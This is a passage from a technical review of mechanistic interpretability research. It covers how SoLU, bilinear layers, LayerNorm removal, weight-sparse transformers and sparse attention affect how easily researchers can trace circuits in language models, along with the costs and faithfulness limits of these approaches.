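The exponential still makes the strongest neuron dominate the others. In the first example, the ratio between the strong neuron and each weak one rises from 4 to 80, and LayerNorm can't undo that, so the network is still pushed to give some features their own neurons. But when no neuron dominates, a feature spread over many neurons can pass through at a small scale, and LayerNorm can then restore it to full size.

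Elhage and colleagues found some evidence of this. One of them sorted about a thousand examples for a neuron that seemed to respond to "left" and "right", especially in descriptions of body parts. Among weak activations, unrelated text was much more common after the LayerNorm than before it. The test covered only one neuron, and the person sorting knew which examples came from before the LayerNorm and which came from after. But the result fits the change in performance, which recovered when spread-out features could pass through again.

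In a later note on the paper, the researchers say they have become more pessimistic about using these ratings as a measure. A neuron can have one clear meaning when it activates strongly and several others when it activates weakly, and SoLU may encourage this. The ratings therefore show that more neurons have recognizable strong activations, but not that more neurons have only one meaning.

Anthropic later gave up on using architecture to prevent neurons from having several meanings. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) explains why with an example of a single neuron that is either on or off. The data contain four equally common features that never occur together, and each predicts a different next token. If the neuron turns on only for the first feature, the network predicts that feature's token perfectly and guesses among three tokens the rest of the time,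 so its average loss is ¾ · ln 3, or 0.82. If the neuron turns on for either of the first two features, the network always guesses between two tokens, and its loss is ln 2, or 0.69. The neuron with two meanings gives the lower loss, even though there is no superposition.

They also trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, and individual neurons still had several meanings. They concluded that architectural changes cannot give every neuron in a language model a single meaning. Their argument doesn't rule out making a larger share of neurons readable, which was the goal of SoLU. Their experiments also restricted only the neurons' activity, not the number of nonzero weights. They turned to sparse autoencoders, separate networks that re-express a trained model's activity as a larger set of features, only a few of which are active at once.

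### Bilinear layers turn each output into a quadratic form

Even if every neuron had a clear meaning, an analyst would still have to work out how a layer computes it. This is hard with a ReLU because the set of active neurons, and with it the effective relation between input and output, changes from one input to the next. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, studied a layer with no activation function at all. It multiplies two linear functions of the input:

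g(x) = (Wx) ⊙ (Vx).

SwiGLU is a gated block of the same form, with SiLU applied to one of the two factors.

If wₐ and vₐ are the rows of W and V for neuron a, the neuron computes

(wₐ · x)(vₐ · x) = xᵀ(wₐvₐᵀ)x.

The matrix wₐvₐᵀ holds a weight for every pair of inputs. Since x₁x₂ equals x₂x₁, we can average each weight with its mirror image without changing the result, which makes the matrix symmetric. An output of the layer adds up all the neurons with output weights pₐ, so it is also a quadratic form:

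y = xᵀQx, where Q = Σₐ pₐ · ½(wₐvₐᵀ + vₐwₐᵀ).

Every symmetric matrix has real eigenvalues λᵢ and perpendicular eigenvectors uᵢ of length 1, so

y = Σᵢ λᵢ(uᵢ · x)².

Each term measures how closely the input matches one direction, squares the result and multiplies it by a fixed number. The terms don't interact, and analysts can calculate all of them from the weights without running the network. There are also fewer terms than neurons. A layer with 2,048 neurons and an input of width 512 has at most 512 terms per output.

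Suppose an output is the product of two inputs, x₁x₂. Its matrix Q has ½ in both off-diagonal places and zeros elsewhere. The eigenvectors point along (1, 1) and (1, −1), with eigenvalues ½ and −½, which gives

x₁x₂ = ¼(x₁ + x₂)² − ¼(x₁ − x₂)².

The two terms cancel if only one input is 1, and the output is 1 if both are. A single positive eigenvalue paired with an equally large negative one therefore indicates a logical AND.

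### What the eigenvectors revealed

Pearce and colleagues first trained a network with a single bilinear layer to classify handwritten digits. Only a few eigenvalues per digit were large. For the digit 5, the first two positive eigenvectors matched the horizontal stroke at the top, in slightly different positions, and the next two matched the lower part. Negative eigenvectors typically matched features of other digits, such as an upward curve where a 5 has its top stroke. Keeping only a handful of eigenvectors lowered accuracy by about 0.01 percentage points. Across training runs with different random seeds, the top eigenvectors had a cosine similarity of 0.8 to 0.9 (1 means the same direction), so the patterns did not depend much on the seed.

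The eigenvectors also revealed a flaw in networks trained without added noise, where some eigenvectors were concentrated on pixels at the edge of the image that few digits reach. Pearce and colleagues used this flaw to construct patterns by hand that made the network misread an image when added to it. Because they designed the patterns from the eigenvectors, without running the network, the patterns' success shows that the eigenvectors describe something the network uses.

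They also tested the method on a puzzle with a known answer. A network had to output "true" if an image resembled a particular picture of a 1 or its negative, and "false" otherwise. In their bilinear network, one eigenvector accounted for nearly everything, and it looked like the target picture. The puzzle suits the method unusually well, because squaring a match gives the same result for a picture and its negative. They also couldn't apply the method to the network in the original puzzle, which had a different architecture.

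Language models are harder to interpret because the outputs of their middle layers have no obvious meaning. Pearce and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to find meaningful directions in a six-layer model with 33 million parameters, trained on simple children's stories. One output feature activated after words such as "not" and raised the scores of positive words such as "good". Its weights resembled an AND because the input features for negation and for negative sentiment interacted strongly with each other but hardly at all with themselves. As in the x₁x₂ example, the weights had one large positive eigenvalue (0.62) and one large negative one (−0.66). An approximation from these two eigenvectors had a correlation of 0.66 with the feature's actual activity.

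The researchers say they picked this example because it was clear. Across many features in three models of up to 335 million parameters, a single eigenvector gave an average correlation of about 0.65 when the feature was active, and for most features two eigenvectors gave more than 0.75. These numbers depend on the autoencoder as well as the model. In one test, training the autoencoder 16 times as long raised the average correlation from 0.17 to 0.59, although reconstruction error hardly changed. In deep models, researchers can therefore read the computation from the weights, but they still need data to find out which outputs are worth reading.

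### The performance cost of bilinear layers

Pearce and colleagues compared activation functions in six-layer models with about 30 million parameters. ReGLU is a gated block that uses ReLU.

| Comparison | Bilinear | ReGLU | SwiGLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss after the same amount of data | 1.337 | 1.332 | 1.321 |
| Loss after the same training time | 1.337 | 1.337 | 1.336 |

SwiGLU reached the bilinear model's final loss with 6% less data, but the bilinear model processed data faster, so the difference almost disappeared when both trained for the same amount of time. A faster implementation of SwiGLU could restore its advantage.

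Fine-tuning can also make an existing model bilinear. SwiGLU's nonlinearity is z/(1 + e^(−βz)) with β = 1. At β = 0, the function becomes z/2, which is linear. Pearce and colleagues gradually lowered β from 1 to 0 in TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, over the first 120 million tokens of fine-tuning, then continued for another 280 million. The final loss was about 0.05 nats higher than that of a model fine-tuned without the change, and the gap was still shrinking. They tried only one schedule and did not analyse the converted model's circuits.

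A post titled *Tensor-Transformer Variants are Surprisingly Performant* replaces softmax attention as well as the activation function. In models with 500 million parameters, the modified version needed about 4% more data to reach the same loss. Allowing for flaws in the comparison, its author estimates that the true result is between 15% worse and 10% better.

Bilinear layers may also make it easier to tell when two networks compute their answers in the same way. *When Are Two Networks the Same?* (2026) proposes a similarity measure based on tensors, the multidimensional arrays of weights that describe these layers. The measure could compare whole computations rather than only their parts, as counting attention heads does.

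### Removing LayerNorm after training

Even in networks with bilinear layers, normalization makes the output harder to analyze. Neighbouring weight matrices can absorb every step of LayerNorm except the division by the standard deviation. The standard deviation depends on the whole residual stream vector, so each component that adds to the stream slightly changes how all the others are scaled in the input to every later block.

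Heimersheim (2024), in *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning*, replaced σ with a constant, its average over a sample of text. Doing this everywhere at once broke GPT-2 small, but the model recovered when Heimersheim replaced one LayerNorm at a time and fine-tuned the model briefly after each step, using about 500 million tokens in total. The best version had a loss of 3.000 on web text, compared with 2.966 for a model that was fine-tuned the same way but kept LayerNorm. On the Pile, a more varied collection, the losses were 2.900 and 2.850. Heimersheim estimates that a gap of 0.05 corresponds to shrinking the model from 117 million to 93 million parameters.

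*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Schaeffer et al., 2025) extended the method to all four sizes of GPT-2. The earlier procedure had failed on the larger models, so the paper added a penalty for differences in σ between tokens. The data required grew more slowly than the model. GPT-2 XL has about 12 times as many parameters as GPT-2 small but needed about 2.6 times as many tokens.

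*Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers* (Kanavalau, Amo Alonso and Lall, 2026) describes a simpler procedure. It mixes each LayerNorm with a fixed rescaling, then gradually shifts the mixture from the LayerNorm to the rescaling in all layers at once. The table compares the final losses on web text.

| Model | LayerNorm kept | All removed one by one (Baroni) | All but the last removed gradually (Kanavalau) | All removed gradually (Kanavalau) |
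|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 3.013 | 3.080 | 3.058 | 3.069 |
| GPT-2 medium | 2.739 | 2.764 | 2.755 | 2.772 |
| GPT-2 large | 2.624 | 2.638 | 2.628 | 2.623 |
| GPT-2 XL | 2.480 | 2.505 | 2.514 | 2.531 |

The increases are small, but Baroni and colleagues found that longer fine-tuning did not remove the gap. LayerNorm therefore seems to give these models a slight lasting benefit, though they perform nearly as well without it.

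### One analysis became exact and another did not improve

Direct logit attribution estimates how much a component, such as an attention head, directly adds to a token's score. Suppose the stream has a value of 4 in some token's direction before the final LayerNorm, and one head contributed 2 of that. If LayerNorm's divisor σ is 2, the token's score is 4/2 = 2. The usual method keeps σ fixed and calculates the head's contribution as 2/2 = 1. But removing the head also changes σ. If σ falls to 1.25, the score without the head is 2/1.25 = 1.6, so the head's true direct effect is only 2 − 1.6 = 0.4.

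Baroni and colleagues measured this error for every attention head in GPT-2 small. It averaged 49% of the size of the true effect in the original model and 58% in a model fine-tuned with LayerNorm. Without LayerNorm the error was zero, which is mathematically guaranteed because a head's contribution no longer changes how the network scales the rest.

They also expected removing LayerNorm to improve attribution patching. Activation patching, which copies activity from one run into another, needs a separate run for every component. Attribution patching uses gradients to estimate the effects of all these swaps at once, but the estimates can be poor, and researchers had often blamed LayerNorm. On 480 sentences of the kind in which John gives Mary a drink, removing LayerNorm did not make the estimates more accurate. The errors probably come from the remaining nonlinearities in attention and the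 feed-forward blocks. The test covered only GPT-2 small and only its residual stream, where attribution patching was already known to do badly.

Removing LayerNorm also reduced massive activations much more than attention sinks. In GPT-2 medium with LayerNorm, the length of the first token's stream rose from about 500 to 3,600 in an early layer. Without LayerNorm, it stayed between about 300 and 500. But the share of heads that gave at least 30% of their attention to the first token fell only from 55.3% to 45.3%. This agrees with the controlled training runs in which a different normalization removed most of the massive activations and left the sinks. The penalty on differences in σ can't fully explain why the first token's stream stopped growing, because this also happened in runs without the penalty.

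### Confidence neurons lose their function

Some neurons in the last layer of GPT-2 have large output weights but hardly change which token scores highest. They write mostly in directions that the output matrix maps close to zero. They still affect the output through LayerNorm, which divides the vector by its standard deviation, σ. A larger vector has a larger σ, so the scores end up closer together. If σ doubles, scores of 2, 1 and 0 become 1, 0.5 and 0, and the probability of the top token falls from 0.67 to 0.51. Researchers call these confidence neurons, or entropy neurons, because they control the model's confidence with little effect on its ranking of the tokens.

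Baroni and colleagues replaced the activity of three confidence neurons in GPT-2 medium with its average. In the original model, the entropy of the predictions, which measures uncertainty, fell by more than 3%, while the loss changed by only about 0.1%. In the model without LayerNorm, neither changed. The neurons still had large weights in that model, so someone looking only at the weights would have mistaken them for working confidence neurons.

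The model without LayerNorm was also overconfident. Its average entropy was 2.53, compared with 2.86 in the original, and the gap between its confidence and its accuracy was larger. Disabled confidence neurons explain only part of the difference between the models. When the researchers ablated the top three confidence neurons in a version of GPT-2 small that still had LayerNorm, its entropy matched that of the version without LayerNorm, but the losses still differed by 0.06.

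In GPT-2 XL, average confidence hardly changed, but a few texts caused extreme failures. On the unfiltered Pile, the model without LayerNorm had an average loss of 130 and a median of 1.09, compared with 2.44 and 1.01 for the original model. Three texts out of 10,000 caused the difference in average loss. They contained tokens, such as tabs, that never appeared in the fine-tuning data. At some positions the loss reached millions, because a fixed divisor doesn't limit how large the scores can become.

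Once the correct token has the highest score, a network can lower its loss simply by making all its scores larger. Kanavalau and colleagues explain that the last LayerNorm is especially important because it prevents this, since lengthening the stream has no effect after normalization. GPT-2 XL had an average loss of 2.53 on the unfiltered Pile when they removed every LayerNorm except the last, and 2.65 when they removed that one too but added a penalty that kept the stream close to a fixed length.

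Keeping the last LayerNorm is safer but gives up the clearest gain in interpretability, because that LayerNorm makes direct logit attribution inexact and confidence neurons work through it. Removing only the other LayerNorms should still make connections inside the network easier to trace, but Kanavalau and colleagues measured loss, training behaviour and speed, and did not test this.

Heimersheim proposes studying models without LayerNorm as stand-ins for the originals, but leaves open whether the findings would transfer. Findings about direct effects on the output may transfer well, but findings about confidence would not, because the mechanism behind confidence no longer works in the stand-ins.

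### Tests at larger scale

None of these studies tested its method on a model like the leading ones of 2026. The SoLU study came closest in size, with a 50-billion-parameter model in 2022, but much of the benefit had disappeared at that size. The largest bilinear language model was the converted TinyLlama, with 1.1 billion parameters, and the largest model without LayerNorm was GPT-2 XL, with 1.5 billion. Kanavalau and colleagues phased out RMSNorm while training models from scratch, but only in models of up to 30 million parameters. The loss rose by 0.7% to 1.5% when they kept the final normalization, and they say it is unknown whether the method works for training models with a billion parameters or more.

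Cost is one obstacle. Elhage and colleagues argue that companies are unlikely to accept even a small loss in performance, because making up for it could add millions of dollars to training costs. Heimersheim doesn't expect production models to stop using LayerNorm either. The survey *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026) notes that gated blocks with a nonlinearity are still the default in deployed models, so anyone who wants bilinear layers has to train a model from scratch. However, the TinyLlama experiment suggests that fine-tuning could be enough, at least at that size.

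Researchers can also leave the model unchanged and use the new component in the tool that analyses it. *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (2026) uses autoencoders that describe the activity of existing language models with quadratic functions. Analysts can then read the geometry of a feature from the autoencoder's weights. The model's performance does not change, but these weights describe a reconstruction of the model's activity, not the computation that produced that activity.

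## Weight-sparse transformers: smaller circuits at a high computing cost

Softmax Linear Units and bilinear layers change what a neuron computes, but each neuron still connects to every channel (coordinate) of the residual stream. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) removed most of these connections by training language models in which as few as one weight in a thousand is nonzero. For simple behaviours, the circuits in these models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary (dense) models with similar loss. But the sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as dense models of comparable ability. A later replication also found that small circuits can misrepresent the model they come from.

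### Training with almost every weight at zero

If a network spreads a concept over many channels, every neuron that uses the concept needs many weights to read it. When weights are scarce, training therefore favours solutions that keep each concept in one place. Gao and colleagues applied this idea to models similar to GPT-2, mostly with eight layers and a width of 2,048, trained on Python code written by OpenAI's models.

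After every training step, the training procedure keeps the largest weights in each matrix, ignoring sign, and sets the rest to zero. For example, if it kept half the weights in a matrix containing 0.9, −0.05, 0.3 and −0.7, the result would be 0.9, 0, 0 and −0.7. All weights can be nonzero at first, but the share kept shrinks over the first half of training until it reaches its target, about 1 in 1,000 in the sparsest models. The optimizer still computes an update for every weight, so a weight set to zero can return if its update is large enough.

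Weight-sparse transformers also limit activations, but less strictly than weights. At most points inside the attention and feed-forward blocks, only the largest quarter of the values pass through. Stricter limits on activations worsened the trade-off between loss and circuit size.

Several other design choices make zeros easier to interpret or free weights for more interesting computations. The models use RMSNorm because LayerNorm would subtract the mean and turn zeros into other numbers. A separate dense table stores how often each token follows another, so the sparse weights don't have to store these frequencies. Most of the models have no positional encoding, and leaving it out made little difference to the loss. Some have a learned option to attend to nothing, like the imaginary token in gpt-oss, and Gao and colleagues found that this led to cleaner attention circuits.

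### Finding a circuit by pruning

To compare circuits, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model has to choose between two continuations of some Python code. In one, it must close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In another, it must continue a variable name with ".add" if the variable is a set and "+=" if it is a string.

Each circuit consists of nodes connected by edges. A node is a single neuron, a single channel of an attention head's queries, keys or values, or a point where a block reads from or writes to one channel of the residual stream. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes. A neuron that reads from one channel and writes to one channel forms a circuit of three nodes and two edges. These nodes are much smaller than the whole heads and blocks that most circuit studies use as units.

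For each task, a pruning algorithm gives every node an on/off switch. Turning a node off fixes its activity at its average over the training data. The algorithm searches for switch settings that give a low loss on the task with few nodes turned on. A switch has no useful gradient, so the algorithm substitutes the gradient of a smooth curve. The usual target is a task loss of 0.15, or a probability of about 86% for the correct continuation. The weights don't change, but the method rescales and shifts the final scores.

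Gao and colleagues used averages instead of activation patching because patching between two prompts misses whatever the prompts have in common. In the set-or-string task, both prompts in a pair use the same variable name, so swapping activity between them would never reveal the part of the circuit that carries the name.

Averaged over the tasks, circuits in the sparse model had one-sixteenth as many edges as circuits in a dense model with similar loss on ordinary code. This ratio held across a range of target losses. When the researchers removed only a task's circuit from the sparse model, performance on that task collapsed.

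Part of this difference comes from counting edges. In a dense model, ten neurons that read from ten channels have 100 edges, while in a sparse model most of those weights are zero. The edge count is still relevant because an analyst has to explain every edge, but it doesn't measure how many fewer neurons or channels the sparse model uses.

For a fixed total number of weights, keeping fewer of them nonzero made circuits smaller but raised the loss. Widening the network while keeping the number of nonzero weights constant made circuits smaller and lowered the loss. A wider network has more places to put the same number of connections, and each neuron has fewer of them. More training data also lowered the loss but generally made the circuits larger. Gao and colleagues had not managed to scale the models beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping them interpretable.

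### How a sparse model closes a string

Small circuits may still be hard to understand, so Gao and colleagues also studied three by hand, spending about one working day on each. They chose tasks whose circuits looked simple. The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges.

The string opens with one of two tokens, a bracket followed by either a double or a single quotation mark. In the first feed-forward block, one neuron is positive for both tokens, so it detects an opening quotation mark. Another is positive for the double mark and negative for the single mark, so its sign distinguishes the two types.

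A later attention head uses the detector as its key and the type as its value. Its query at the last token is always positive, so the head attends to the opening mark and copies the type. If the opening mark has an attention score of 5 and nine other tokens have scores of 0, the opening mark gets 94% of the attention. If its value is 1 for double and −1 for single, the head outputs 0.94 or −0.94. A positive output raises the score of the double closing mark, and a negative output raises that of the single one.

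The researchers used ordinary code, as well as the task, to test the claim that the query is constant. Fixing the query at one value raised the loss by 0.000026 nats per token, while setting it to zero raised the loss by 0.000147. A constant query therefore preserves most, but not all, of what this channel contributes.

### Counting brackets by averaging

The second circuit predicts whether a list closes with one bracket or two. It first marks every opening bracket in the residual stream. An attention head in layer 2 has a query close to zero, so it attends almost equally to all tokens and outputs the average of these marks. The model uses this average as its measure of nesting depth.

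A head in layer 4 turns the average into a yes-or-no decision. It uses the average as its query, and the option to attend to nothing acts as a threshold. If the average is high enough, the real tokens score above the threshold and the head writes a signal that leads the model to output two closing brackets. Otherwise, the head attends to nothing.

An average is a poor way to count because it falls as the text gets longer. The table shows what would happen with a threshold of 0.15.

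| Text | Opening brackets | Tokens | Average | Decision | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat list | 1 | 10 | 0.10 | One bracket | Yes |
| Nested list | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | Two brackets | Yes |
| Long nested list | 2 | 20 | 0.10 | One bracket | No |
| Flat list after a comment with an unmatched bracket | 2 | 12 | 0.17 | Two brackets | No |

Gao and colleagues predicted both kinds of error from the circuit and then found them in the unpruned model. On long nested lists, the errors followed the decline in the average. Dense models of similar ability also failed on long lists. They may compute a similar average, but other mechanisms could cause the same failures.

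The researchers used the pruned circuit to predict a specific, unexpected failure, and that failure occurred in the full, unpruned network. This is the best evidence in the paper that a pruned circuit can describe the model it came from.

However, this simplified circuit of 7 nodes and 4 edges leaves out parts that the researchers considered redundant, including 11 attention channels and 48 neurons. They rescaled other parts to compensate. One attention layer, for example, mainly amplified the depth signal. Replacing its contribution to that channel with a rescaled copy of the earlier signal raised the loss on ordinary code by 0.0007 nats per token, compared with 0.004 for deleting the contribution.

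The third circuit tracks whether a variable named "current" is a set or a string. One head copies the name to the token where the code defines the type, such as "set()". When the name appears again, a later head matches it with the stored copy and retrieves the type. An induction circuit uses two heads in the same way.

Ideally, analysts could find circuits by following the connections from any neuron, without choosing a task first. How feasible this is depends on how many connections the components have to the rest of the network.

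| Circuit | Main components | Edges to the rest of the network |
|---|---|---|
| Closing a string | 2 neurons and 2 attention channels | 41, of which the circuit uses 9 |
| Counting brackets | 6 channels | 283, plus 1,217 for the parts left out |
| Tracking a variable's type | 7 attention channels | 100 |

Gao and colleagues are optimistic about doing this for the string circuit but expect it to be difficult for the other two. Even in the sparse models, some concepts are spread over several nodes that also serve other purposes. Some nodes also encode information, such as nesting depth, in how strongly they activate, so an analyst can't describe them as simply on or off.

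### Why sparse models are expensive

Graphics processors are fastest when they multiply solid blocks of numbers, but the nonzero weights in these models are scattered. According to Gao and colleagues, Nvidia's H100 chip can perform about 989 trillion operations per second with its specialized matrix units but only about 60 trillion with the general units that handle scattered weights efficiently. Most of the computation in their training code is therefore still multiplication by zeros, which could in principle be skipped.

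Better code for multiplying sparse matrices would solve only part of the problem. Training must compute updates for all the weights to determine which should become nonzero, and the optimizer stores running statistics for all of them. The gradual transition from dense to sparse also takes half of training. Many neurons stop activating altogether, which wastes more computing.

Gao and colleagues expect improvements in all these areas, but not enough to close the gap. Even a chip designed for sparse models would need extra wiring to connect any input to any output, which would leave less room for arithmetic. They conclude that such models are unlikely to ever reach frontier capabilities. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, likewise lists scalability and unstable training as the method's main limitations.

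In *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, one of the researchers says the need to train a new model is a downside of weight sparsity rather than its purpose. Limiting the number of weights ensures that interactions between neurons are sparse, whereas limiting the number of active neurons doesn't restrict how many connections run between them.

The paper proposes two uses that don't require a sparse frontier model. Researchers could build sparse models up to the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, and look for patterns that recur in larger dense models. They could also train a sparse model to match a dense one on a narrow but important set of inputs, such as those involving deception or refusal.

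### Bridges to dense models

The second proposal depends on translating between the two models. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model together with bridges, small maps placed before every attention and feed-forward block. At each point, an encoder converts the dense model's activity into the sparse model's, and a decoder converts it back.

Training rewards translations that are close to the other model's actual activity. It also rewards hybrids of the two models for matching the complete dense model's predictions. Some hybrids start as the dense model, cross a bridge and finish as the sparse model, and others do the reverse.

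An analyst can then choose a channel in the sparse model, calculate how it should change, and use the bridge to convert this into a change in the dense model. Gao and colleagues tried this with one dense and two sparse models, each with four layers. In one test, they chose a channel that records the type of quotation mark. They gave the dense model a string that opened with a double mark and shifted the model's activations in the direction corresponding to a single mark. This steeply raised the probability of a single closing mark.

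In the other test, the sparse channel indicated whether a line of code should end in a colon, as a line starting with "while" does. After a line ending in "return True", the same kind of change made the dense model more likely to predict a colon, but the effect was weaker.

Both results show that a direction found in a sparse model can control a dense one, but not that the dense model computes the quotation mark or the colon through the same steps. The researchers picked both channels by hand and describe the results as preliminary.

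### When a pruned circuit misdescribes the model

Pruning searches the enormous number of subnetworks in a large network for one that performs well, but it may find one that the complete model doesn't use. Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, tested this with three sparse models and one dense model, each with two layers and trained on simple English stories.

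The main result mostly held up when Drori counted nodes rather than edges. The sparse models still had smaller circuits on two of three tasks. One was choosing "he" or "she" to match a name, and the other was a simplified version of the task in which a sentence mentions two people. On the third task, choosing between a full stop and a question mark, only two of the three sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense one, and the reduction was smaller.

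Drori then gave the pruning algorithm a nonsensical task. After a sentence such as "when leo went to the woods", the correct next word was "is" for a male name and "when" for a female one. The algorithm found a circuit of about 30 nodes that gave the correct word a probability above 95%, compared with about 10 nodes for a similar result on the ordinary pronoun task. It is somewhat reassuring that the nonsensical task needed more nodes, but 30 is still very few for a behaviour that the model had no reason to learn.

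Pruning could also change how a circuit worked. In the original model, one head attended from the last word to the name. After pruning, it attended equally to every word and relied on value channels that were active almost only at names. Other nodes changed meaning, including one that was positive for male names in the original model but negative for female names in the pruned one.

The most serious failure occurs on prompts such as "when rita was at the house, alex hugged her". Drori pruned on sentences in which the two people had opposite genders, so a circuit could predict the pronoun either by matching the gender of the first name or by choosing the opposite of the second. The complete model also chose the right pronoun 81% of the time when both people had the same gender. The opposite-gender rule always fails in that case, so the model can't have relied on it. Yet many of the 77 pruning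 runs that reached the target loss produced circuits that used only the opposite-gender rule.

Normalization contributes to the problem. Pruning shrinks the residual stream, and the final LayerNorm then scales up what remains, so a weak signal from a few nodes can look strong. When Drori fixed LayerNorm's divisors at their values from the complete model, the circuits became much larger. They generalized better to same-gender sentences in one model but worse in another.

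Drori's criticism applies to pruning rather than to sparse training, and it doesn't apply directly to OpenAI's circuits. Drori set removed nodes to zero because this gave smaller circuits, but later suspected that setting them to their average values would have been more faithful. With averages, the pronoun circuit would have needed about 100 nodes. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI used averages, checked their three main circuits by hand and used the bracket circuit to correctly predict errors in the complete model. The criticism applies more to their 16-fold figure than to these three circuits, because that figure comes from automatic pruning on all 20 tasks.

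A commenter on Drori's post suggests a stricter test, in which an opponent chooses which nodes outside the proposed circuit to turn off, trying to make the loss as high as possible. A circuit that works only because the missing parts happen to cancel out would fail this test.

### Testing one weight at a time

Studying weights without choosing a task also avoids the problems of pruning. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) studied individual nonzero weights from feed-forward blocks this way. They set one weight to zero, found the places in a text where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model describe these places with short Python functions. A function might check, for example, whether the current word is "import" or "from".

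Two tests score each description. The first removes the weight everywhere except where the description applies, and the second removes it only where the description applies. Suppose removing the weight completely raises the loss by 0.00040. If keeping it only at "import" and "from", where the description applies, leaves an increase of 0.00002, the description recovers 95% of the effect. If keeping it everywhere else leaves an increase of 0.00038, those other places recover only 5%. A weight passes if its description recovers at least 75% of the effect, the remaining places recover at most 25%, and the description applies to no more than half of the text.

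The table shows the percentage of sampled nonzero weights that passed. The last column counts only weights whose average score on ten more pieces of text was reliably high enough.

| Model | Text used to write the description | New text | Robust on ten new texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, sparse | 37.3 | 35.3 | 15.0 |
| Drori, sparse | 21.4 | 17.2 | 9.6 |
| Drori, dense | 13.2 | 9.0 | 1.5 |
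| Pythia-70m, dense | 12.0 | 5.0 | 0.4 |

The comparison between Drori's two models is the most informative, because both learned from the same stories. The other two models differ in data as well as sparsity, and code may be easier to describe with short rules.

Dense models are also at a disadvantage because each of their weights usually has a tiny effect, which is hard to measure reliably. But Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim found the same ordering when they compared weights with effects of similar size. The ordering also held whichever of four language models wrote the descriptions, although switching between them changed the percentages by up to 30 points in the less strict tests.

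Weights can be more specific than the neurons they belong to. One neuron in OpenAI's sparse model responds to numbers and has only nine nonzero input weights. Several of these weights matter for different kinds of number, such as one-, two- or three-digit numbers.

But even in the best case, 85% of the nonzero weights failed the robust test. Some may have a clear role that the method can't express, because its descriptions mostly concern one token and its immediate neighbours. For example, a weight that matters only inside an open string would probably fail. For the weights that do pass, the description covers when the weight matters, but not what it computes or how it works with other weights, all of which was needed to explain the string circuit.

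Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim add that zero weights are trivially interpretable, so most of a sparse model's parameters have an explanation. This is true but not very informative, because all of the model's behaviour comes from the nonzero weights.

### Making only attention sparse, after training

A much cheaper approach is to start with an existing dense model and remove connections between tokens rather than weights. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, add a gate to every possible connection in a head. The attention from token i to token j becomes

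a′ᵢⱼ = Gᵢⱼ · aᵢⱼ,

where aᵢⱼ is the ordinary softmax weight and Gᵢⱼ is either 0 or 1. The gate opens with probability σ(qᵢ · kⱼ), so the model learns which connections to keep through its queries and keys. Because the gates come after the softmax, a head with nothing to fetch can output exactly zero.

Fine-tuning minimizes the expected number of open gates while keeping the loss below a chosen limit. The pressure to close gates increases automatically when the loss is below the limit and decreases when it is above.

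| Model | Original loss | Limit on loss | Connections left |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 3.48 | 3.50 | 0.22% |
| OLMo-7B | 2.25 | 2.29 | 0.44% |

The final losses were within 0.01 of these limits. The average GPT-2 head was left with far fewer than one connection per token. The texts were only 64 tokens long for GPT-2 and 512 for OLMo, so we don't know whether so few connections would be enough for long documents.

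The remaining connections are easier to follow. On a task of copying a sequence of letters, Draye and colleagues needed 61 heads to explain 90% of the original GPT-2's preference for the correct answer, but only 9 in the sparse version. Most of these showed a clean induction pattern. Across all tasks and both models, the circuits had 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer edges. (An edge here is a connection between two tokens in a head, so these numbers are not comparable with the 16-fold reduction in weights.)

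They also traced how features influence one another in the two versions of GPT-2. For the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", five heads in the sparse version carried 80% of the influence from the features for "large" to the answer "small", compared with more than forty heads in the original. Analysing such a network of features took minutes instead of hours in the sparse version, because closed connections need no calculation.

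The feed-forward blocks are still dense, so this method clarifies where information moves but not how neurons transform it. The researchers also found their circuits by keeping the highest-ranked components and freezing the rest, and reported results for whichever kind of ablation gave the smallest circuit. Drori's results are a reason to check such circuits on inputs outside the original task.

In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) make the weights of an existing model sparse without training a new one. They approximate a dense weight matrix W by the product of two sparse matrices, A and B. Each intermediate unit takes input from a few places through A and sends output to a few places through B, and researchers can turn it off as they would a neuron. Fitting the two matrices takes less than 1% of the data that competing methods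 need to train their replacements.

When the replacements were equally accurate, Yan and colleagues typically needed fewer edges to reproduce a behaviour than with those methods. They replaced single matrices in models of up to 27 billion parameters. Replacing all 48 attention and feed-forward matrices in GPT-2 small could let errors accumulate from layer to layer, so they fine-tuned the nonzero values. The product only approximates the original matrix, so a circuit found this way still needs testing in the original model.

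### Reading dense models in 2026

The case for sparse training depends partly on how hard dense models are to interpret, and researchers disagreed about this in 2026. Gao and colleagues could explain a few simple behaviours of small sparse models almost completely. However, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic has moved away from seeking a complete account of a model's mechanisms, which has proven difficult, and towards work that can help with safety within about 18 months. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had announced a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

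Others argue that dense models are more readable than researchers assumed. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues report that an ordinary language model's activity can be described as sparsely with its neurons as with sparse autoencoders, and they trace circuits directly through those neurons. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata goes further and proposes that superposition was the wrong explanation for many neurons that seemed to have several unrelated meanings.

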